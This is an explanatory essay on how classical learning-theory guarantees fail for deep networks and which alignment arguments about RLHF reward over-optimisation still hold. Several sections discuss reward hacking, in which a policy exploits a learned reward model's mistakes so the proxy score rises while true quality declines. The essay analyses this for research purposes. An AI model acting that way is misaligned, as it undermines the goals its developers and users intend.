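# Which premises of classical learning theory fail for deep networks, and which alignment arguments survive without them

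## What does classical learning theory assume, and how do alignment arguments use it?

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of learning from examples. Its basic question is when a rule that works on the examples it was learned from will also work on new cases. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid much of its foundation around 1970, and in 1984 Leslie Valiant introduced its best-known model, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. A typical result in the field guarantees that, with enough data and under certain premises, the learned rule will very probably make few errors.

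AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Alignment researchers often borrow ideas from learning theory, most often overfitting, in which a model matches its training examples closely but does badly on everything else. The idea is a natural one to borrow because developers train AI systems on imperfect measurements of what they want. But the theory's guarantees depend on premises, and deep networks (neural networks with many layers and often billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters) violate several of them. An argument that relies on the theory may therefore still be a proof or only an analogy.

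### A reward model as a learning problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common method for turning a language model into an assistant, and one stage of it is an ordinary learning problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. In one of its examples, the prompt asks who the South African president is, and the annotator prefers a response that names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source over one that says "Jacob Zuma". Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which assigns a number r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. The usual assumption is that annotators prefer response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a larger difference in reward makes the choice more predictable.

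*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) defines the standard terms, which apply directly to reward models. The model class H is the set of reward functions that training can choose from, such as every function that one network can compute as its parameters vary. A loss is a penalty for one prediction; the simplest loss is 1 if the reward model ranks a pair wrongly and 0 if it ranks it correctly. Training error is the average loss over the m comparisons in the dataset. True error is the expected loss on a fresh comparison from the distribution D that produced the dataset. Nobody knows D, so nobody can compute the true error. The learner instead uses empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the member of H with the lowest training error.

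Empirical risk minimization can overfit badly. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David illustrate this with a rule for predicting whether a papaya tastes good. The rule looks up the recorded answer for any papaya in the sample and predicts "not tasty" for all others. Its training error is zero, but its true error in their example is one half. A reward model could overfit in the same way by storing every labelled comparison and always favouring the first response in any new pair. If the display order is random, it does no better than chance on new pairs.

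### Three sources of error

How far a trained model falls short of the best conceivable predictor depends on four models: that best predictor f*, the best member of the class f_H, the member with the lowest training error f_ERM, and the model f̂ that training actually returns. With L for true error, Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, write the shortfall as

L(f̂) − L(f*) = [L(f̂) − L(f_ERM)] + [L(f_ERM) − L(f_H)] + [L(f_H) − L(f*)].

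The brackets on the right are, in order, the optimisation error, the estimation error and the approximation error. Approximation error arises when no reward function in the class reproduces the annotators' pattern of choices. Estimation error arises because the dataset is finite, and the best fit to its comparisons is rarely the best fit overall. Optimisation error arises because training stops short of the best fit to the dataset. The formula leaves out the mistakes that even f* makes if annotators disagree.

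Maier and colleagues, who go on to argue from this identity that continued optimisation ends in loss of control, describe all three terms as non-negative. For the optimisation term that is not right. f_ERM minimises training error, not true error, so a training run that stops early can return a model with a lower true error than f_ERM has. If f_ERM is the memorising rule, most alternatives are an improvement. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, measure optimisation error on the training data instead, as the training error of f̂ minus the lowest training error in the class, and this quantity cannot be negative. The cost is that the identity becomes an inequality:

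expected shortfall ≤ approximation error + 2 × (expected largest gap between true and training error in H) + expected optimisation error.

The middle term covers every member of the class at once. A guarantee that the term is small is called uniform convergence, and most classical proofs work by establishing it.

Practitioners often accept optimisation error on purpose. Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet introduced the term "optimisation error" for the case where computation is the scarce resource. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) recounts their argument that, in that case, a rough fit to all the data can have lower error than a precise fit to part of it.

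### The four premises

The simplest classical guarantee uses four premises, and each one bears on a particular error term.

| Premise | What it means for the reward model | Error term it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | The class of candidate reward functions is small relative to the number of comparisons | Estimation |
| Training finds the best model | Training returns the candidate with the lowest training error | Optimisation, which becomes zero |
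| Independent draws from one fixed distribution | Each comparison comes independently from the same source, and so do the new ones | Estimation |
| Realisability | Some candidate ranks every pair as the annotators do | Approximation, which becomes zero |

Capacity measures how many different labellings a class can fit. For a finite class, the number of members is a crude measure of capacity. Infinite classes need other measures, such as the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

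The proof for a finite class shows where each premise is used. A candidate is bad if its true error exceeds ε. A bad candidate ranks one random comparison correctly with probability at most 1 − ε. Since the comparisons are independent and all come from D, it ranks all m of them correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are |H| candidates, so the probability that any bad one fits the whole dataset is at most |H|e^(−εm). Realisability ensures that a perfect fit exists, and exact minimisation ensures that training returns one. So with m ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε comparisons, the returned model has true error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates, with ε and δ both at 5%, 337 comparisons are enough.

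### Theorems that need fewer premises

Not every classical theorem needs all four assumptions. Agnostic learning theory, which David Haussler formalised in 1992, drops realisability. It guarantees only that the returned model's true error is at most ε above that of the best model in the class. For a finite class, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² examples suffice, which for the same million candidates is about 14,000, compared with 337 under realisability. The guarantee is also weaker, because if the best candidate ranks 30% of pairs wrongly, the returned one may rank up to 35% wrongly.

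The assumption of identical distributions can also be partly relaxed. In an exercise in the same textbook, each example is drawn independently from its own distribution, and the reader is asked to prove that the same bound, |H|e^(−εm), holds when error is measured on the average of those distributions. This result would cover a reward model trained on a changing mix of prompts, provided that one fixed rule in the class decides every comparison, which would not be the case with a changing pool of annotators who have different standards. The result doesn't cover a distribution that appears only after training.

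Online learning theory does not assume that examples are independent. The learner receives them one at a time, in a sequence that an adversary may choose, and the guarantee bounds its total loss relative to that of the best single member of the class in hindsight. Jiao and colleagues note that most analyses based on a model class still assume exact minimisation, including those that allow more parameters than data points by limiting the size of the weights. They also present proofs that replace this assumption with a convergence guarantee for projected gradient descent on networks with a special parallel structure.

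For each premise, there is some theorem that doesn't need it, but that theorem either has a weaker conclusion or relies on a new premise instead.

### True reward and proxy reward

In the next stage of RLHF, developers train the language model to produce responses that score higher under the reward model. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and each response is an action.

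The true reward is the quantity the designer wants to increase, which usually nobody can measure in full. The proxy reward is the measurable score that training or selection increases instead. In RLHF, the proxy is the reward model's output.

Suppose the proxy reward and the true reward both start at 0, and training raises the proxy to 10 and the true reward to 6. The proxy has overstated the gain, which means only that it rose more than the true reward did. The policy is still better than before. Now suppose further training raises the proxy to 15 while the true reward falls from 6 to 2. This fall in the true reward while the proxy keeps rising is called decline, and over-optimisation means training past the point where decline begins. At 2, the policy is still better than the one the developers started with. Whether the true reward ever drops below 0 is a separate question.

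The literature on "reward hacking" often fails to distinguish these outcomes. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines the term as there being an action whose proxy reward far exceeds its true reward. A policy could meet that definition even if it never took the action and its true reward only rose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) instead requires that optimisation shift probability towards outputs that raise the proxy and degrade the true objective, which is decline. Proving that reward hacking occurs under the first definition therefore doesn't prove that it occurs under the second.

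A proxy can also overstate gains in the true reward without the true reward declining. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected true reward then rises linearly with the proxy, with slope Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)). If the variances are equal, each extra point of proxy reward adds half a point of true reward on average, however far the selection goes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes another kind of damage, in which errors in the proxy only slow the rise of the true reward because the policy stalls around mediocre outputs.

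### The overfitting argument

The argument that carries learning theory over into alignment runs roughly as follows.

1. A learned reward comes from a finite set of human judgements, so it is wrong somewhere.
2. Training searches a very rich class of policies for the ones that score highest.
3. A rich model trained hard on a finite dataset fits the accidents of that dataset, and its true error goes up.
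4. In the same way, a policy trained hard on a learned reward fits the reward model's mistakes, so more optimisation must end in harm.

Some sources state the conclusion without qualification. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) says the optimised policy "will inevitably find and exploit inaccuracies" in the learned reward, resulting in absurd or dangerous behaviour. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says only that the policy "may" discover outputs that exploit these inaccuracies, and that true preference eventually "saturates or decreases". Since true preference could level off without falling, the textbook leaves open whether the policy's behaviour gets worse.

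Step 3 is the weakest part because the classical guarantees show only that a small class and enough data make overfitting unlikely, not that a large class causes it. In fact, networks that can fit randomly assigned labels often predict real ones well. The closest classical result to a proof that learning must fail is the no-free-lunch theorem. For any learning algorithm and any sample smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution on which a perfect rule exists but, with probability at least 1/7, the learned rule is wrong at least 1/8 of the time. The theorem does not show that a given developer faces such a distribution.

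Definitions in the alignment literature can have the same gap. Under a 2022 definition, a proxy is "hackable" if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability does not determine whether the policy that training produces is beneficial, detrimental or catastrophic.

The move from step 3 to step 4 has its own problems. In supervised learning, the training error is an average over draws from the same distribution that defines the true error, so more data closes the gap between them. A reward model can also be wrong because annotators choose responses that only appear to match their intent, and more labels of the same kind would not fix that. Gao and colleagues set this problem aside in their experiments. Reward modelling also lacks a single fixed distribution from the outset, because the policy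 generates the responses to be scored. As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score text unlike the text the annotators compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a separate quantity for this, the mismatch between a reward model's accuracy on its training distribution and its accuracy on what the optimised policy produces.

Gao and colleagues do connect the two phenomena, but in the opposite direction from the argument. They treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. In overfitting, the proxy is the score on a finite sample. Findings about overfitting therefore need not hold for other cases of Goodhart's law.

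### Telling a derivation from an analogy

We can test an argument of this kind by listing the premises its proof uses, removing those that fail for the system in question, stating any replacement premises explicitly, and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the argument is a derivation. Otherwise, the comparison may still be a good reason to run an experiment, but it does not guarantee the conclusion.

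The finite-class bound shows both results. Without realisability, the agnostic theorem still gives a weaker conclusion. But if the policy generates the data, the step that multiplies m equal probabilities together fails, and the original proof proves nothing without a different premise.

A conclusion can still be true when a premise of its proof fails. The smallest reward model trained by Gao and colleagues had 3 million parameters. If each parameter takes up 64 bits, a rough version of the agnostic bound in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook requires about 38 billion comparisons to guarantee an error within ten percentage points of the best in the class. Gao and colleagues trained on 90,000, which is too few by a factor of several hundred thousand. Yet all of their reward models kept improving as the data grew beyond about 2,000 comparisons.

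Similarly, a flaw in the pessimistic argument from overfitting does not show that hard optimisation is safe. In the same experiments, a larger reward model stood in for the human judges, and the score it gave first rose and then fell as optimisation against the smaller reward models continued. This decline was measured directly, so the evidence for it does not depend on a theoretical derivation.

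## Why do capacity bounds say nothing about large networks?

The finite-class bound depends on the number of functions in a class, and a large network can compute too many functions for the bound to be useful. Rademacher complexity and VC dimension are finer measures because they depend only on which labellings the class can produce on a set of inputs. They also give no useful guarantee for large networks, and how they fail matters for any argument that infers bad behaviour from a rich model class.

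### What the bounds state

Treat a reward model as a classifier h that outputs +1 if it ranks the first response higher and −1 if it ranks the second higher. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m comparisons, every h in the class H satisfies

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + R̂(H) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

Here L(h) is the true error and L̂(h) the training error. The last term allows for an unlucky sample, and with 50,000 examples and δ at 5% it is below 0.02. The middle term is the Rademacher complexity of the class on the training inputs:

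R̂(H) = average over σ of the maximum over h in H of (1/m) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ).

Each σᵢ is a label of +1 or −1 chosen by coin flip. The sum measures how well h agrees with these random labels, and the maximum selects the member of H that agrees best. If the best member matches 60% of the random labels on average, the complexity is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The complexity ranges from 0 for a single fixed function to 1 for a class that can match every labelling. At 1 the bound is vacuous, because it allows an error of 1 even when the training error is zero.

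*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) explains why the bound has to cover every function in the class. If a function is chosen before the data are drawn, its training error is an average of independent draws, so it is close to the true error except on a few atypical datasets. But different functions can have different atypical datasets, and training chooses a function after the data are drawn, so it could always choose one for which that dataset is atypical. Uniform convergence rules this out by requiring every function's training error to be close to its true error on all datasets outside a single small set.

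The VC version replaces R̂(H) with a term of order √(d/m), where d is the VC dimension, so it is informative only when the number of examples m is much larger than d. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that worst-case VC bounds for networks grow at least in proportion to the number of parameters. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues show that a two-layer network with 2n plus the input dimension weights can fit any labelling of n distinct inputs. They project the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, and give the network one hidden unit per input, which switches on just before that input's position. Each unit can then correct the output at its own input without changing the outputs at earlier inputs on the line. For 50,000 small colour images, this network has about 102,000 weights.

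### The random-label experiment

The construction shows what some setting of the weights could do, and Zhang and colleagues also tested what ordinary training does. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories such as "cat" and "truck", and replaced every label with a random one. They then trained standard image classifiers on it with the same settings they had used for the true labels. Training used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights a little after each small batch of examples. The results below are for networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or artificially varied copies of the images. On the true labels, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy.

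| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks took longer to fit random labels than true ones, but only by a small constant factor. They also fitted the training set when the researchers replaced the images with random pixels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million images and 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of the random labels. It still learned 91.18% with weight decay and dropout (another standard safeguard against overfitting).

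A class that fits random labels this well has a Rademacher complexity near its maximum of 1. This inference has a small gap because the definition uses two labels and the experiment used ten or a thousand, but Zhang and colleagues expect the same result on related two-label problems. For the small Inception network, the bound is then true error ≤ 0 + about 1 + 0.02, while the measured test error was about 14%.

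Tightening the constants would not help. The complexity term depends on the class and the images but not on the true labels, so it has the same value in both runs. The gap between training and test error was about 90 percentage points in the random-label run, so a valid bound must be at least that large in both runs, even though the gap in the true-label run was 14 points.

### Counting only the models that training finds

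SGD never outputs most of the functions a network can compute, so perhaps the bound should cover only the smaller class it does output. After 2016, many researchers therefore derived bounds from the size of the trained weights, or from how far they had moved from their initial values, instead of from the number of parameters.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked two such bounds on a five-layer network that learned to classify handwritten digits. As the number of training examples m grew, the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^(0.68). Doubling the data cut the error by about a quarter and raised the bounds by 60% or more. The bounds rose because the weights moved further from their starting point when there were more examples to fit. These experiments updated the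 weights after every example, and larger batches gave better results.

Those bounds might just have been poor, so Nagarajan and Kolter asked how good a bound of this type could be. They kept only the models that the training algorithm outputs on typical datasets, the smallest class a uniform bound could cover and still apply to the trained model. Even then, the bound is nearly vacuous in some cases, and their simplest example is a linear classifier.

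Each input in this example has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise part has D independent normally distributed coordinates, where D is much larger than m. Each coordinate has variance 32/D, so the squared length of the noise part is close to 32. The weights start at zero, and the algorithm takes one gradient step per example. The resulting signal weights are 2mu, and the noise weights are the sum of all the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

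The classifier is right when its output times the correct label is positive. The signal always contributes 2m × 2 × (1/m) = 4 to this product. On a new input, the noise adds almost nothing, because in so many dimensions a fresh noise vector is nearly perpendicular to the stored ones. The total is about 4, so the classifier is right. On a training input, the noise vector matches its own stored copy and adds about 32, for a total of about 36. Reversing the sign of that input's noise changes the total to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier is wrong.

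The proof then runs as follows.

1. Take a training set S and reverse the noise in every example to get a second dataset, S′. The model trained on S gets all of S′ wrong.
2. The noise is symmetric around zero, so S′ has the same distribution as S. Nothing marks it as an atypical dataset.
3. A uniform bound may ignore one set of datasets with total probability δ, here at most 1/4. S falls in that set with probability at most δ, and so does S′, so at least half the time neither does. Since the trained model nearly always has true error below a small number ε, some S exists for which that also holds.
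4. For this model, the true error is at most ε and the error on S′ is 1. The bound has to cover the difference, so it is at least 1 − ε.

The uniform bound fails even if every model in the pruned class has true error below ε. Each model has its own bad dataset, and a uniform bound can't exclude a different dataset for each model.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Test error fell steadily with more data. Yet when they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label, the network misclassified all the moved points. This result is empirical, since nobody has an exact formula for the trained network. They conjecture that large networks in general learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny irregularities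 around the training points.

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge most of the result's limits. The result doesn't rule out useful uniform bounds for training with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. It also applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the gap between true and training error in both directions. On S′ the model's error is higher than its true error, whereas a developer worries about true error being higher than training error. The proof doesn't cover purely one-sided bounds, though Nagarajan and Kolter knew of no straightforward way to make the existing techniques one-sided.

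The result also doesn't contradict the classical theorem that a classification problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds for the class. Learnability requires success on every distribution. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for that without explaining why one algorithm does well on one distribution.

Recent papers sometimes cite Nagarajan and Kolter's result without these limits. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) credits them with proving that any uniform bound over a fixed set of models must be vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain models that memorise noise. They proved that uniform bounds fail in particular examples, and the mechanism is different, since every model in their pruned class predicts well. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization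 in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) describes uniform bounds as often loose and sometimes misaligned with observed behaviour, which is closer to the original result. Researchers still use uniform bounds. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) derives one tied to the path that training takes, and *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) derives one for shallow networks, using Rademacher complexity measured from the starting weights.

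### Benign overfitting and double descent

A model that fits noise exactly can still predict well, contrary to the older intuition behind capacity bounds. Zhang and colleagues fitted a kernel method (a linear model on a very large set of derived features) exactly to the handwritten digits, with no regularisation. It misclassified only 1.2% of new digits, and adding regularisation did not improve on that.

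*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes for a model that fits noisy data exactly. Overfitting is benign if the predictions are still right almost everywhere, tempered if they are roughly right but clearly worse because of the noise, and catastrophic if they are wrong everywhere. When Zhang and colleagues randomised a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every label and test error rose steadily as the fraction grew, which looks like tempered overfitting.

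Double descent is a related pattern in which test error first falls as a model grows, then rises to a peak around the size at which the model can just fit the training set, and then falls again. In a linear model, the peak occurs when there are as many features as data points, because there is typically only one exact fit and it has to match every noisy label. With more features, there are infinitely many exact fits, and error can fall again because the standard least-squares method picks the one with the smallest weights. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the same curve appears during training when model size is held fixed.

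*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that these findings, which surprised many people in the late 2010s, never called for a new theory. It traces double descent back to at least 1989 and reproduces benign overfitting with a degree-150 polynomial and a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. The polynomial can fit pure noise, but when the data are simple, the fitted curve is simple too. On Wilson's account, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity don't capture this because they penalise everything a class could fit, however strongly training is biased towards simple fits. Other long-standing bounds (PAC-Bayes and compression bounds) do account for this bias.

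### Which models are large in this sense?

Whether a model is in the random-label regime depends on the size of its training set as well as its parameter count. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on random bit strings, which can only be memorised, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. They cite a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments). At that rate, the model could store about 3.6 gigabytes, but its training text takes up roughly 7 terabytes, so unlike the image classifiers, it could not memorise its training set.

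Reward models, by contrast, can have more than enough capacity to memorize their training labels. The labels of the 90,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues used contain at most 90,000 bits. If their smallest reward model stores as much per parameter as the models of Morris and colleagues, it can store about 120 times that many bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter in much smaller transformers, but even at that rate the reward model could store more than 25 times as many bits as the labels contain. These comparisons are rough because storing random strings is a different task from storing preferences.

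### The inference that fails

The theorems remain true, but their capacity condition does not hold for large image classifiers, and probably not for many reward models. Such models may still predict well. With the small Inception network, the same class and training method gave a small gap between training and test error on true labels and a huge one on random labels, so the size of the class cannot explain the difference.

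The overfitting argument in alignment has the same fault, because it bases its prediction of harm on the richness of the policy class. A sound version would need premises about which policies training reaches and how the reward model errs on their outputs, and neither can be inferred from the size of the policy network.

Benign overfitting results don't give optimists about alignment much support either, because they assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. That assumption stops holding for a reward model once the policy changes.

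## Which generalisation guarantees still hold for deep networks?

A capacity bound allows the same gap between training error and test error for every function that a network can compute. Description-length bounds allow a small gap for models with a short description and a large one for the rest. Description-length bounds have produced useful guarantees for large networks, including language models trained by reinforcement learning, though researchers usually had to compress the model first.

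### The description-length bound

Suppose that, before seeing the data, we choose a way to write each model as a string of bits so that no model's string is the beginning of another's. Let k(h) be the length of model h's string. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−k(h)) over all models is at most 1. Suppose also that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that the n examples are drawn independently from one distribution. The proof then takes three steps.

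1. For a single model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading sample. The true error exceeds the training error by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²).
2. Allow model h a failure probability of δ2^(−k(h)). Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to this and solving for t gives t = √((k(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).
3. By Kraft's inequality, the failure probabilities of all the models add up to at most δ.

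So with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √((k(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

This is often called the Occam bound, after the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. If every model in a finite class gets a string of the same length, k ln 2 equals ln|H|, the quantity in the finite-class bound. Giving some models shorter strings than others tightens the bound for those models. The bound holds for whatever model training returns, so it needs neither realisability nor exact minimisation.

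With a million examples and δ at 5%, a model coded in 100,000 bits has a generalisation gap of at most 0.19. A billion 16-bit weights stored raw take up 16 billion bits, which raises the bound to 74 and makes it vacuous. The bound depends mainly on the ratio of bits to examples. It becomes vacuous at about 2.9 bits per example, and guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires about 0.03.

The Occam bound also handles the random-label experiment, where Rademacher complexity failed. If a network has memorised n coin-flip labels, anyone with the inputs could recover the labels from the network, so its code must be at least about n bits long. The allowance is then at least √(ln 2/2), or 0.59, which is above the real gap of 0.5. A network of the same design trained on true labels may have a much shorter code and so a much smaller allowance.

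### From code length to a prior

PAC-Bayes theory generalises this argument. Instead of a code, the researcher chooses a prior P, which is a probability distribution over models, before seeing the data. Training produces a second distribution Q, and the guarantee concerns the average error of a model drawn from Q. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard version, due to David McAllester and tightened by Andreas Maurer. For losses between 0 and 1 it is

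average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

The KL divergence here measures how far training has moved Q from P. If Q puts all its weight on one model h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)). A code corresponds to the prior P(h) = 2^(−k(h)), which turns this into k ln 2 and recovers the Occam bound, apart from a small logarithmic term. (A related family of bounds uses the mutual information between the sample and the chosen model, and also applies to selection bias.)

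The formula does not include the number of parameters. Suppose that a fraction 2^(−100) of the prior's probability falls on weight settings that fit the data well, and that Q is the prior restricted to those settings. The divergence is then 100 ln 2, or about 69, whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion. Listing every weight takes far more information because the list fixes every digit, including digits that don't affect the predictions.

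A prior can also be based on earlier training. Bazinet and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, on 60% or 70% of the CIFAR-10 training set. They then put a distribution around its weights and trained that distribution further. The divergence was only about 1.6, and the resulting bound on the error was 14.0%, compared with a measured test error of 11.3%. The bound is valid only if the prior is independent of the examples counted in n.

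### Certificates for unmodified networks

Most of these guarantees apply only to a compressed or randomised version of a network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) claims one for networks exactly as trained. Its method divides the input space into 200 regions and adds to the training error a term that depends on how many training images fall in each region. For 30 public ImageNet classifiers with up to 645 million parameters, the paper reports error bounds between 30% and 56%, depending on the network and the choice of regions.

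The theorem cannot be right as stated. With randomly chosen regions, the added term is 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks, because it does not depend on the network. The theorem requires only independent draws and a bounded loss, so it should also cover the Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on ImageNet with random labels. That network got 4.8% of its training labels wrong, so the theorem would bound its true error at about 41%. But every classifier has a true error of 99.9% when labels are random among 1,000 categories. The mistake appears to be a step in the proof that conditions on the trained model and then treats the training examples as independent draws, which they no longer are because the model was fitted to them.

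Bazinet and colleagues have a sounder way to bound the error of an unmodified network. Whenever the network misclassifies an input, either a simpler surrogate model also misclassifies it or the two models disagree. The network's error is therefore at most the surrogate's error plus the rate of disagreement. A compression or PAC-Bayes bound can limit the surrogate's error, and measuring the disagreement requires only unlabelled held-out inputs.

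The bounds are valid but loose. For a ResNet18 with a test error of 5.84% on CIFAR-10, a compressed surrogate gave a bound of 35.06%. The best surrogate gave 17.36%, but the researchers trained it on a random subset of the data and tested it on the rest, so its bound relies on an ordinary test rather than compression. They also held out about 9,000 images to measure disagreement between the surrogate and the network. Using those images' labels, Hoeffding's inequality alone would bound the network's error at about 7.4% with the same 99% confidence. The method is therefore mainly useful where labels are scarce and unlabelled inputs are plentiful.

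### Compressing the training run

Language models can be shortened by quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, but the code still grows with the number of weights. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, encode the training run instead. Their procedure repeats these steps:

1. A student model, which starts from publicly known weights, generates a list of candidate texts. It uses a shared random seed, so anyone can regenerate the same list.
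2. A teacher model, trained on real text, picks one candidate. The selection rule ensures that the picks follow the teacher's own distribution.
3. The code records the position of the pick in the list. This takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student, so it costs little where the two already agree.
4. The student trains on the pick.

Anyone with the recorded positions can repeat the run and recover the student exactly. The code's length depends on how much the student had to learn from the teacher, not on how many parameters the student has.

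Tokens in a text are not independent, so Qiu and colleagues use a bound for language models that is related to the Occam bound. It limits the gap in average loss per token to C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C. Here C is roughly k ln 2 divided by the number of training tokens, k is the model's code length in bits, V is the vocabulary size, and Σ reflects how much the loss varies. They trained models on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing, and reached code lengths near 1 bit per parameter. The previous best bounds used 4-bit quantisation. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and with Σ left out, the formula gives a gap of about 0.6 at 1 bit per parameter and 2.0 at 4 bits. For comparison, guessing uniformly among all tokens gives a loss of 10.8.

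Two of their findings bear on the idea that richer models overfit more. Among models with the same loss, the larger ones had shorter codes, even as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. When the researchers trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then got worse, because the code grew faster than the training loss fell. In these experiments, repeating data weakened the guarantee, but increasing model size did not.

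However, the certificate covers only the student's loss after smoothing, which keeps the loss bounded. It doesn't cover the teacher or any model trained in the usual way. Qiu and colleagues also calculate an upper limit on the expected code length without writing out the code, because encoding time grows exponentially with the divergence.

### Certificates for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's answers, for example by running tests on its code. The model writes the text that is scored, which seems to break the premise of independent draws. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, avoid this problem by separating the randomness from the model. The prompts are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and a standard trick allows the random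 numbers for choosing tokens to be drawn in advance. Each answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the model. Since the model influences neither the prompts nor the random numbers, the Occam proof still works with reward in place of loss. The argument extends to tasks with several steps, but not to environments that change between training and deployment.

Zhu and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. A LoRA adapter is a set of small weight matrices added to a model while its original weights stay frozen. Even the smallest standard adapter took too many bits to encode to give a useful bound, so they trained a far smaller adapter to imitate the first one and rounded each of its numbers to one of five levels. The four training sets, in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, contained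 between 439,000 and 2.5 million prompts. To estimate the average reward, they sampled 64 answers to each of 4,096 prompts.

At 95% confidence, the certified accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the compressed model's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. On the three smaller datasets, the penalty for code length was 7 to 8 points, which by the formula corresponds to a code of about a kilobyte or less, compared with about 8 gigabytes for the base model's full weights at 16 bits each. The certificate covers only the compressed adapter, which kept 84% to 97% of the original adapter's accuracy.

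### Certificates for AI judges

Developers also use language models as judges that label another model's responses safe or unsafe. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) fine-tuned five such judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on four safety datasets. Like Zhu and colleagues, they encoded only a compressed adapter. The smallest adapter for an 8-billion-parameter judge took 64 bits for its weights and another 512 for the scaling factors needed to decode them. Sharing one scaling factor across all layers cut the total from 576 bits to 80. By the Occam formula, an 80-bit code gives a gap of about 0.2 even with 792 examples, the size of the smallest dataset.

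On the largest dataset, BeaverTails (about 300,000 examples), standard LoRA adapters needed at least 0.8 million bits and their bounds were vacuous. The adapters with a shared scaling factor had certified error rates of 17% to 23%. The guarantee again came with some loss of accuracy, as their measured error was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than that of the standard adapters.

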